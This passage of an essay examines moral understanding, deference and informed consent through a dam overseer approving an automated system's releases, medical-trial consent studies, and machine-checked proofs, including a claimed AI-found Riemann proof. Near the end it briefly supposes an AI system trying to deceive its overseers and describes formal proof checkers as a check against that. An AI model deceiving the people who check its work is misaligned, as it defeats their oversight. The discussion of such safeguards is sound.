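These philosophers also disagree about what Eleanor lacks. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa rejects Hills's list as too narrow and proposes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. One of her objections is that the list can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A woman who has lost her home to a flood may be quicker than a philosopher to see what is wrong with a plan to flood somebody else's, even if she explains it less well. On Sliwa's account, that counts in favour of her moral understanding. Ursula would also have a lot of moral understanding on this account, but Eleanor's one correct answer is little evidence that she could find the next.

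Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that explaining why things are right or wrong is at most part of moral understanding. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise its price. The manager can explain why this would be wrong but doesn't see that as a reason not to do it. Dishaw says that the manager has bad motives but also fails to understand how a fact bears on what to do. A weak-willed manager would conclude that he shouldn't raise the price and then do it anyway, whereas this one never reaches that conclusion.

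People can also grasp this and still choose wrongly. Dishaw borrows Sliwa's example of Anna, a journalist who is about to leave for a war zone. She can tell her family where she is going, which will keep them awake with worry, or she can lie to them. She thinks carefully and decides to lie. Suppose this is a mistake. Anna can't understand why lying is the right choice, because it isn't. But she sees that dishonesty counts against lying and that her family's distress counts against telling the truth, so it would be harsh to say she doesn't understand her situation at all. An overseer who has to choose between two harms may be in the same position.

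### Whose fields?

Suppose that the automated system at the reservoir now proposes releasing 560 cubic metres a second instead of 500. The dam would then survive an inflow of up to about 791, which is 13% above the forecast. But suppose also that the river below the dam can carry only 500 before it spills over farmland. Over 48 hours, the choices are as follows, treating the lake as a box and the inflow as steady:

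| Release (m³/s) | Inflow at which the dam overtops (m³/s) | Margin above forecast | Water spilled onto farmland (million m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 731 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 530 | 761 | 9% | 5.2 |
| 560 | 791 | 13% | 10.4 |
| 600 | 831 | 19% | 17.3 |

At 560, the spilled water would cover ten square kilometres of fields about a metre deep. No one can tell from the table where to stop, because each step makes the town below the dam safer and the farmers worse off.

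Suppose a hydrologist estimates that there is a 10% chance of an inflow above 731 and a 2% chance of one above 791. Releasing 560 instead of 500 would then cut the risk of overtopping from 10% to 2%, but would flood the farms for certain. Let F be the harm of flooding the farms alone, and D the harm if the dam overtops, which would flood the town and the farms together. The expected harm of releasing 500 is 0.10D, and that of releasing 560 is 0.98F + 0.02D. So 560 does less expected harm if:

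D > 12.25F

The overseer can take the hydrologist's word for the 10% and the 2%. Howell calls this empirical moral deference, because it affects her moral conclusion but concerns only facts, and he sees little wrong with it. She can't determine from measurements whether a flooded town is more than twelve times as bad as flooded farms. Even using the formula means taking a moral position, since it allows a smaller risk to many people to outweigh a certain loss to a few, which a farmer might reasonably dispute.

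If the overseer accepts 560 because the system recommends it, the source of the system's weights matters. Howell describes a man who asks a priest whether to tell his parents a comforting lie. The man and the priest share values, and the priest is only better at working out what those values imply. Howell finds this kind of reliance less troubling than taking the values themselves from someone else, but more troubling if the person doesn't know which values the adviser is using. If the local council had debated how to weigh homes against crops and the system applied the result, the overseer would be relying on the system much as the man relies on his priest. If she has never asked where the weights came from, she can't know whether she is accepting a calculation or somebody's opinion about what farms are worth.

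On Hills's account, her action loses its moral worth if she defers. That loss is her own and looks small compared with a flooded town, and a farmer caught in the flood has no obvious interest in how much credit she deserves.

But he may lose something too, because if he asks why she chose his fields, she can only tell him that the system recommended it. He is also less safe. Suppose the system counts only the crops in the fields, and thirty seasonal workers are sleeping in a barn there. An overseer who understands that danger to people would count far more than damage to crops has a reason to ask whether anyone is there, but an overseer who has only heard that 560 is the right choice does not.

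Fileva thinks the loss also falls on the community. In her view, people in Western societies treat morality, like voting, as something everyone should take part in, because no single adviser can be trusted to see every side of a question. She adds that some religious and traditional societies divide the work differently. She mentions two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who refuse to judge whether the king's war is just. One says that if it is unjust, their obedience clears them of the crime. If the overseers of every dam on a river deferred to the same system in this way, one bad weight in it could flood farms along the whole valley without anyone having objected.

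The soldiers may also be wrong about the crime. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, Harman (2019) accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from others but argues that a false moral belief doesn't excuse wrongdoing. If flooding the farms was wrong, then on Harman's view the overseer's belief that it was right doesn't excuse her.

She can still be right to defer when the storm arrives. If she has an hour to decide and good evidence that the system, or a colleague, judges such cases better than she does, Enoch's duty requires her to follow the better judge. Insisting on 500 until she could see the case for 560 herself would leave the town with the 10% risk. And if she can't come to see it within the hour, Sreenivasan would say she loses no understanding by deferring.

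However, she had more than an hour to prepare. The storm came with little warning, but anyone could have foreseen that somebody would one day have to choose between the farms and the town. She could have spent the dry season finding out how the system weighs them and asking the people who live there what they think of the weights. An overseer who defers during her first storm may have no better option, but Knutzen's complaint applies to her if she is still deferring on the same question ten years later.

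Those conversations would also involve some deference. Jones and Schroeter argue that deliberating well with other people can require limited moral deference, and that too much trust in oneself can derail the deliberation. A farmer who has been through a flood may know better than the overseer how bad it is to lose a herd that his family bred over three generations. The overseer may not fully see this for herself, but she would be foolish to give his judgment no weight until she could.

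## The patient who signs: assent and authorisation

An overseer who simply accepts the system's view about the farms is acting as doctors once expected patients to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, twentieth-century medicine replaced an ethos of "doctor knows best" with one that tries to put patients in charge of their own care. Patients usually know far less about an operation than the surgeon does, so bioethicists have had to ask how much a person must understand for their consent to count.

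### Submitting and authorising

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, describe a patient called John who goes along with his doctor's plan because he takes it as an order. They compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child puts up with the spanking, but nobody would say he authorised it.

A patient who authorises a treatment uses his own authority to let the doctor act. He then shares responsibility for the results with the doctor or takes on all of it, depending on the circumstances, provided that the doctor isn't negligent. Faden and Beauchamp add that he must understand that he is giving this permission and taking on this responsibility. A patient like John, who thinks the decision is the doctor's, may be just as willing to have the treatment, but he assents to it without authorising it.

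On their account, a patient gives informed consent if he meets four conditions:

1. He acts with substantial understanding.
2. Other people do not substantially control what he does.
3. He acts intentionally.
4. He authorises a professional to go ahead.

A patient who refuses an operation can also meet the first three conditions, so the fourth is what makes an action consent. A patient can consent without anyone having explained the operation to him, since a patient who is a physician, for example, might already understand it well enough.

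John's kind of assent is easy to find. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), an interview study of cancer patients and the staff who treat them, one professional recalled patients who, after agreeing to join a trial that assigned treatments at random, asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?"

Submission and authorisation can be hard to tell apart from what a patient says. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could authorise his doctor to make every decision about his treatment. A patient who says "You decide" may have thought about it and chosen to trust his doctor's judgement, or it may never have occurred to him that he had a choice.

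Hospitals need something easier to check, so "informed consent" has acquired a second sense, which requires only that the patient's agreement satisfy the institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp illustrate the difference with Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin sister after a car accident. Carol has expected this choice for years and understands it well, but the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so although she authorises the operation, her consent is legally invalid. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient who signed it did not.

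The same two failures could occur at a dam. An overseer whose shift ended ten minutes ago may fully understand a release but no longer have the power to approve it, while her replacement signs the log without reading it. Faden and Beauchamp think we should judge the rules by the standard of real authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer signatures that don't express real authorisation.

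### What people in medical trials understand

If consent requires substantial understanding, many people who join medical trials may not have given it. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, understood. The share of correct answers varied enormously from study to study:

| What participants had to understand | Lowest result | Highest result |
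|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 63% | 100% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 54% | 96% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 10% | 96% |
| The trial carried risks or side effects | 7% | 100% |

Some of this variation comes from differences between the tests. One study let patients look up the answers in the consent form, which helps explain the scores of 100%. The others tested memory, in one case up to five years later, so some people who failed may have understood at the time and forgotten. A larger analysis, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies and gives steadier estimates. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw, and 67% understood the potential risks.

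Participants often know that they are free to refuse but don't know what might happen to them if they agree. Of 50 American cancer patients in one of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 90% knew they could withdraw, but only 20% answered correctly about the risks. In *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025), a study of 80 men invited to join a prostate cancer trial, more than 80% knew they could decline, but fewer than half answered correctly about the risks.

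Patients' own impressions are a poor guide to how much they understand. In an Argentine study in the 2021 review, 51% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 334 healthy adults asked to imagine joining a trial of a stroke drug. Each person read one of three consent forms and answered 14 questions. People who read a 14-page form in simple language got 79% right on average, compared with 66% for the original 21-page form and 69% for a 3-page summary. In all three groups, at least 93% felt well informed.

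Researchers are also unsure how to measure understanding. In *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies and judged only three of the measuring tools to be of high quality, and the most widely used questionnaire was not among them.

In *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*), Bair (2026) argues that hospitals wrongly treat understanding as something that happens inside patients when information reaches them. Hospitals then ask patients whether it has happened. Bair follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that understanding is an ability that people show by using it, and so considers "teach-back", in which the patient explains the treatment to the doctor, a better test. According to Bair, methods like this improve comprehension more consistently than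 making the forms easier to read.

This fits well with Hills's list of abilities, but teach-back on its own mainly tests one of them, explaining in one's own words. The overseer who had heard only "Release 500 or the dam overtops" could have reworded that sentence too. A doctor could learn more by also asking about something she hadn't covered, such as what the patient would do if he developed a fever the night after the injection.

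### The minimal view

Medical research has continued despite findings like these. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes a panel of experts who agreed on which facts people must understand to give valid consent to research on stored biological samples. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing them and retaking the test. For several of the facts, over 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who had missed them.

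Millum and Bromwich think that these second thoughts were sound. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), they define valid consent as consent that succeeds in waiving a right, such as a patient's right that nobody stick a needle in him. To give it, they argue, a person needs to understand only three things:

1. that he is giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what he is consenting to.

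They do not deny that consent has other conditions, such as freedom from coercion. They deny only that the person must understand anything more.

Without the first two, the person isn't consenting at all. If a doctor asks to take some blood and the patient thinks she is asking about the traffic, his "yes" permits nothing. The third needs more explanation because people can describe the same act in many ways. They could describe taking blood as "doing something to someone's body" or as moving a steel tube in a certain direction at a certain speed. Millum and Bromwich choose the description that captures how the "yes" changes what the doctor may do. The patient must know that the doctor will put a needle in his arm and remove some blood. If he thinks she wants to draw a picture of his blood, he has not agreed to the needle.

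Their hardest case is Vincent, who needs a muscle biopsy. Dr Al-Bishi asks if she may insert a needle into his arm, and he says yes, picturing the thin needle used for blood tests. The biopsy needs a much wider one, called a gun needle. Vincent would have refused if he had known this, but he is squeamish and had declined a chance to look at the equipment.

Millum and Bromwich argue that his mental picture doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Freya texts Massimo that she is outside in her car. He imagines a red Corvette and finds a white Mini, but he understood her message. What matters is which kind of needle Vincent and the doctor each took the question to be about:

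| What Vincent took "needle" to mean | What Dr Al-Bishi meant by it | What Vincent has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | A gun needle |
| A blood-test needle | Any medical needle | A blood-test needle only |
| A blood-test needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

In the first case Vincent's consent is valid, even though the needle would have horrified him. In the third it is invalid, though the doctor did nothing wrong if she had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. Vincent might struggle to say which case he was in. Millum and Bromwich accept that people sometimes can't tell whether consent is valid without asking further questions.

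### Miguel and the risks

Miguel has advanced lung cancer. His oncologist, Dr Llewellyn, invites him to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine that is very unlikely to help him. She gives him a full consent form, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. He happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether he is worried about the risks, and he says he is sure it's safe because she is a doctor.

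As Millum and Bromwich read Faden and Beauchamp, a patient must understand every fact that would incline him towards agreeing or refusing. The risks of an experimental vaccine would probably be among those facts, so Miguel's consent would be invalid. On the minimal view, his consent seems valid as long as he knew he was agreeing to an injection of an experimental vaccine.

Millum and Bromwich defend their view by varying the story. In one version, Dr Llewellyn tells Miguel about the two risks she knows of, and he understands them. The vaccine has two more that nobody has discovered. His consent seems valid, because otherwise nobody could consent to a new drug. In another version, she knows about a third risk and hides it from him, and his consent seems invalid. Miguel understands the same things in both versions, so his understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich's explanation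 is that the doctor takes control of his decision by hiding the risk.

In another version, the scientist running the trial has a bushy beard. Beards make Miguel so anxious that he would have refused had he known, but it never occurs to Dr Llewellyn to mention it. Miguel's consent is clearly valid even though he didn't know about the beard.

These cases show that a patient needn't understand everything that would have swayed him, but they leave open whether he must understand at least some of the risks, because in all three variations Miguel understands the risks Dr Llewellyn has told him about. In the original story, he seems to think there are none.

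Another argument from Millum and Bromwich also applies to the original story. It makes sense to say that someone agreed to an injection without knowing its risks, but not that he agreed to it without knowing it was an injection. People also agree to lend their cars without asking why the borrower needs one. This explains well what agreeing to a particular act requires, but it doesn't show whether agreement should be enough to waive the right, especially when the danger is serious.

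### A thumbs-up from the rubble

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), supports this objection with an example. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out straight away, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. She can wait for engineers who could free him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. Or she can prop up the roof with a beam that will crush his foot. They share no language, so she uses gestures, which convey only that she could move him, and he responds with a thumbs-up.

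A refugee gives a medic a thumbs-up to move him. He knows that he is giving permission and what she will do, and she has hidden nothing from him. Yet Dougherty denies that the thumbs-up is valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic can't justify moving him by saying that he agreed to it. She has to work out what is best for him, much as she would if he were unconscious.

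Dougherty's explanation starts from the purpose of consent, which is to protect people from what others might do to them while letting them lift that protection when it suits them. A standard for valid consent that is too low protects them badly, while one that is too high makes them miss out on things they want, such as useful operations. So a person must be in a good enough position to choose. If a doctor knows that someone agreed only because he wasn't in such a position, she can't rely on his agreement. Under this rule, people can still consent to dangers that nobody has discovered, such as those of radium in 1900.

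The standard is not very high. A patient who can't follow an explanation of a side effect may still grasp roughly how likely it is and how bad it would be, and Dougherty thinks he can then accept the risk. He needs to know the main risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Miguel seems not to know even this much. Dr Llewellyn had no reason to doubt him before the first injection, but she has one now. If he agreed only because he thought the vaccine was safe, she should not give him a second dose on the basis of the same "yes".

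Millum and Bromwich could reply that the refugee's consent is valid but that the medic has other duties to him. They say something similar about Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. They think Billy may understand enough to waive his rights, but that it may still be wrong to enrol him, because doctors also have a duty to help people decide well, and this duty is stronger when more is at stake. In practice the two sides would often give the same advice, and in dangerous cases both would want the doctor to check that the patient grasps the danger.

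In *When understanding fails*, also in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Pinto (2025) rejects the minimal view on different grounds. Some Covid-19 vaccine trials gave people increasing doses until they became ill. In others, people who received a placebo, a dummy injection, could not get a real vaccine because that would have spoiled the results. Pinto argues that participants who didn't understand these things did not validly consent, even if they had every chance to learn them. He holds that a person must understand where a trial departs from the norms of the medicine they are used to.

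The minimal view may be able to accommodate part of this. A person who hears "vaccine" from a doctor normally takes it to mean a dose that the doctor expects to be safe. If the doctor means a dose that may be large enough to make him ill, they are talking about different things, like Vincent and Dr Al-Bishi. The ban on getting a real vaccine is harder to accommodate, because a participant could know exactly what was in the syringe and still not know that he had to go without protection for months.

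Pinto's rule would also be useful at a dam. Suppose an overseer has approved dozens of releases, each of which ended when the storm did, and the next proposal is to keep the gates open for another week. It may look much like the others on her screen, but the extra week is what she most needs to notice.

### Letting a committee understand instead

Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that a participant in a trial may not need to understand much if somebody else has checked the trial properly. As Millum and Bromwich report the argument, the point of requiring understanding is to let competent adults protect their interests. If reliable, independent reviewers have found that the likely benefits to participants outweigh the risks, joining is in a patient's medical interests whether or not he understands why. Sreenivasan also reasons that if doctors let people refuse in ignorance, they should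 let them join such a trial in ignorance too.

He still thinks researchers should take reasonable steps to inform people, and that participants need to know what consenting means and have a basic idea of what will happen to them. In that sort of trial, his requirements are almost the same as the minimal view's.

The argument doesn't cover trials that are bad for the participants' health on balance. Reviewers may allow an early trial like Miguel's because of what doctors could learn from it, although he is very unlikely to benefit. Millum and Bromwich note that their view differs from Sreenivasan's in such cases. Sreenivasan's reasoning implies that Miguel would have to understand more, because nobody else has protected his interests, while Millum and Bromwich hold that he needs to understand the same three things as before.

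Even a favourable review covers only part of what matters to a patient. A committee can judge whether a treatment is likely to extend the lives of people with his disease, but it can't know that he would rather spend his last months at home than in a clinic. He can weigh that preference only if he knows how much of his time the trial will take.

Sreenivasan's argument also works only if the reviewers understand the trial. If they approved it because the researchers seemed trustworthy, the patient would have no more protection than before.

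### Saying yes on other people's behalf

Like those reviewers, an overseer is appointed to check a proposal so that the people it affects don't have to, and most of those people never see it. It is therefore doubtful that she can approve it with as little understanding as a patient may have.

Millum and Bromwich hold that their three conditions apply to sex and contracts as well as to medicine, but in all of these a person waives her own right. The overseer of a dam has no such right over the farmers' fields. If she approves a release of 560 cubic metres a second, she uses the authority of her job, and the water spills onto farmers who haven't agreed to it.

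The three conditions still apply to her in part. If she thought she was only confirming that she had received a weather report, she would have approved nothing. If she took 560 to be an upper limit but the system's plan was for a constant flow, the mismatch would be as great as the one between Vincent and Dr Al-Bishi.

But suppose she meets all three conditions and knows nothing else. She knows that she is approving a release, that she could refuse it, and that the gates will let out 560 for 48 hours, but she doesn't know that this will flood the farms. The gate operators could reasonably take her "yes" as permission, just as doctors may act on consent they have no reason to doubt. The farmers would still have a serious complaint against the overseer.

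A patient can choose to remain ignorant in a way that an overseer can't. Dougherty compares a patient who ignores an information sheet to someone who ticks a box without reading the terms and conditions. If something in the small print later harms him, he can't complain that he didn't know, because he chose not to find out. An overseer's ignorance can harm people who made no such choice, such as a farmer whose fields are flooded. For the same reason, a patient may tell his doctor to do whatever she thinks best, but an overseer who gave the system the same instruction would be giving up the job she was appointed to do.

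Parents who consent for their children fall somewhere in between. In a South African study in the 2021 review, 79% of 192 parents and guardians answered correctly about the risks of a trial, but only 51% about its benefits. However much her child trusts her, a parent who signs the form without reading it can't say that the risk was hers to take, as she could if she were joining the trial herself.

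As Millum and Bromwich read it, Faden and Beauchamp's standard requires a person to understand the facts that would sway her own decision. This makes sense for a patient, whose own life is at stake, but it doesn't transfer unchanged to an overseer either. By that standard, an overseer who cared nothing for farmers would not need to know about the flood, because it wouldn't change her mind. Yet the facts she needs depend on what matters to the people at risk and on what her employers appointed her to prevent.

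Millum and Bromwich's account of professionals fits the overseer better than their account of patients. They think that a researcher who hasn't kept up with her field may obtain valid consent and still have failed in her duty, because people rely on her to know about dangers that others have already reported. An overseer's approval can likewise be both effective and negligent. The minimal view therefore still holds as an account of when the gate operators have permission to act, but it requires the overseer to understand far too little for her approval to be a useful check.

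Her employers might answer that an engineer has already checked the plan, so her signature need only be valid. This is Sreenivasan's argument again, and it may be right if the engineer is reliable and independent of whoever drew up the plan. But then the engineer is the one protecting the farmers. Although the overseer's signature gives them somebody to blame, it doesn't make them any safer.

Dougherty's requirement comes closer to what the overseer needs, because it covers the main risks and the alternatives, and it doesn't become easier to meet when the adviser explains badly. But Dougherty also thinks that a person needs less understanding to refuse than to consent. A man who is too drunk to consent to medicine for his nausea can still refuse it, and the staff may not force him to take it. The overseer can't refuse safely, because the dam will overtop if she keeps the gates shut, so she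 needs to understand the storm just as well to refuse as to approve.

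## Proofs that no person can follow

Suppose a computer had checked every step of a proof that the dam will hold and found no gap. The overseer would then have something better than an engineer's word, but the proof runs to millions of lines and nobody can follow it. She would have excellent knowledge that the dam will hold and no understanding of why. Mathematicians have disagreed about the worth of such proofs since 1976.

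### Colouring a map

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. They listed nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain one of them. They then showed that any map containing one of these arrangements could be shrunk, coloured with four colours, and expanded again without needing a fifth. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

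A person can follow that outline, but checking the arrangements took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat the work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look through all of it and check it. He imagined Martians who have a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon first proves his results in the usual way, but later starts announcing that some proofs are too long to write down and that he has verified them himself. The other Martians come to accept results because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that accepting a result because a computer had verified it was much the same, and that doing so made mathematics partly an experimental science.

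Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. Surveying can also miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood didn't point out the mistake in it until 1890.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) explains that a formal proof is worked out down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually with software to check every step. After Gonthier's proof, people no longer had to trust the programs that Appel and Haken had written for the job, only a general-purpose checker. The proof increased people's certainty that the theorem is true much more than their understanding of why it is true.

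In a 1994 essay, William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, suggested that mathematicians were uneasy about the computer proof mainly because they wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true. He wrote, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The gap Thurston described is now much wider. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. Mathematicians care because the positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

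On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, with no written argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real figure was 60,000.

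Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any such proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement rather than a different one? Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean? Lean had recently had a bug that a proof could exploit.

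Answering all four questions for the Riemann hypothesis took a day and showed that the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the right one. Several checkers, some written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Formal proofs show that two of these checkers can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

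Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were, and the Riemann proof came last. Alpöge himself wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he would do his best to understand the argument.

Mathematicians have made some progress since. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

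1. Certain weighted sums over the primes never rise above a particular limit.
2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would push those sums over the limit, so there isn't one.
3. The zeros that matter lie symmetrically about ½, so there are none with a smaller real part either.

Experts understand the second and third stages well, but the first is difficult. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page working guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the first stage to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a shorter derivation, which also leaves the crucial bound on the primes unproved. In early December, mathematicians understood why the Riemann hypothesis is true if the first stage holds, and they knew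 that the first stage holds without understanding why.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for forty hours a week would need nearly 23 years to read the original and about five weeks to read Sernau's. A very determined person might now be able to survey the proof. It is less clear that she would understand it, since a person can check that every move in a chess game is legal without seeing what either player is trying to do.

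This case is awkward for the view that understanding is just a large amount of well-connected knowledge. Alpöge's files contain every truth in the argument and every logical connection between them, yet nobody understands the argument. A reductionist can fairly reply that the truths are in the files and not in anybody's head, since people know only the conclusion and a few of the steps. But then understanding requires knowledge that fits in one person's mind in a form she can use, and no checker can supply that.

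### What the medallists said

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medallists had issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas enough to teach them to students. The medallists fear that companies racing to produce solutions will destroy this process.

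Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that they are wrong. He does think that people learn a lot from trying to solve problems. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the cubes (0, 1, 8, 27, 64), then the differences between them (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), until he reached a row of sixes. He got nowhere with Fermat, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them far better than he otherwise would have.

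Proofs and Prompts published two more replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. He thinks they can build on machine-made proofs in the same way, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about the value of understanding but finds it odd to blame machines for producing results in bulk when universities have rewarded people for doing so for decades. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will improve only at proving theorems. AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide, which gives some support to that doubt.

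Nguyen is closer to right about the overseer. The overseer wants the dam to hold, and a new insight into hydraulics would be a bonus. Understanding is a luxury for her too, if she can be sure of the result in some other way.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede might doubt that she can be. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they observe that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe something without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, each reader can check the proof. A person who can't follow it seems to lose this advantage and to be back in the situation of the Martians and Simon.

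But Alpöge published every step, whereas Simon offered only his word. Anyone with a large enough computer can run a checker on those steps, including one she has written herself. People who accept the result do rely on whoever wrote the checkers, but they don't have to trust Claude. If Claude had made a mistake or tried to deceive them, the checkers should have rejected the proof. This makes formal proof unusually attractive to anyone who has to approve an AI system's work, because she can use it without first deciding whether the system is honest.

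### Knowing what the theorem means

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to know what the statement means. This differs from the understanding the medallists prize. Most mathematicians understood what the Riemann hypothesis meant when nobody had any idea how to prove it. A person with a checked proof may not need to understand why the statement is true, but if she doesn't know what it means, she has learned only that some string of symbols is a theorem, like the boy in Sliwa's version who has no idea what "faulty wiring" is.

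Buzzard gives an example of how easily people can get a statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two short lines of Lean seem to state this, but the Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon have noticed that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone had written "odd numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". The sum of two odd numbers is even, and a power of an odd number is odd, so the two sides of the equation can never be equal. Any student could prove this, and every checker would accept the proof, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

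Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows how a person can check that she understands a formal statement. About twenty lines of Lean state what Alpöge proved. The page removes one clause at a time so that the reader can work out what changes. Without the clause that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because zeta is zero there. Another clause excludes the number 1, where zeta has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean assigns zeta a value of about −0.977 at 1. An early version of the formal statement lacked this clause and would have been false if the assigned value had been zero. The value isn't zero, so the clause makes no difference. A reader who can work this out for each clause understands what Alpöge proved, even if she couldn't follow a page of the proof.

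Twenty lines is unusually short. A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He writes on Xena that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against one that would make it too easy to prove.

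Readers can also go wrong by looking at the written paper instead of the formal statement. Buzzard counts 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could assume so. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a related problem that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanies. An overseer who reads a clear explanation with "checked by computer" at the bottom should therefore ask whether the computer checked that explanation or something else.

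### Software with a proof

Engineers use formal proofs too. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. Their proof took about 200,000 lines, and a computer checked it. Meeting this specification rules out many ordinary bugs, such as those that make a system crash.

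The guarantee depends on assumptions that the team listed, including that the hardware works correctly and that so does the compiler, which translates the C code into instructions for the processor. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some machines, but not the need to trust the hardware. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets. A proof about C code can't rule out such flaws, because it depends on the processor behaving as its designers intended. Somebody choosing an operating system for a hospital could have asked about the processor without reading any of the proof.

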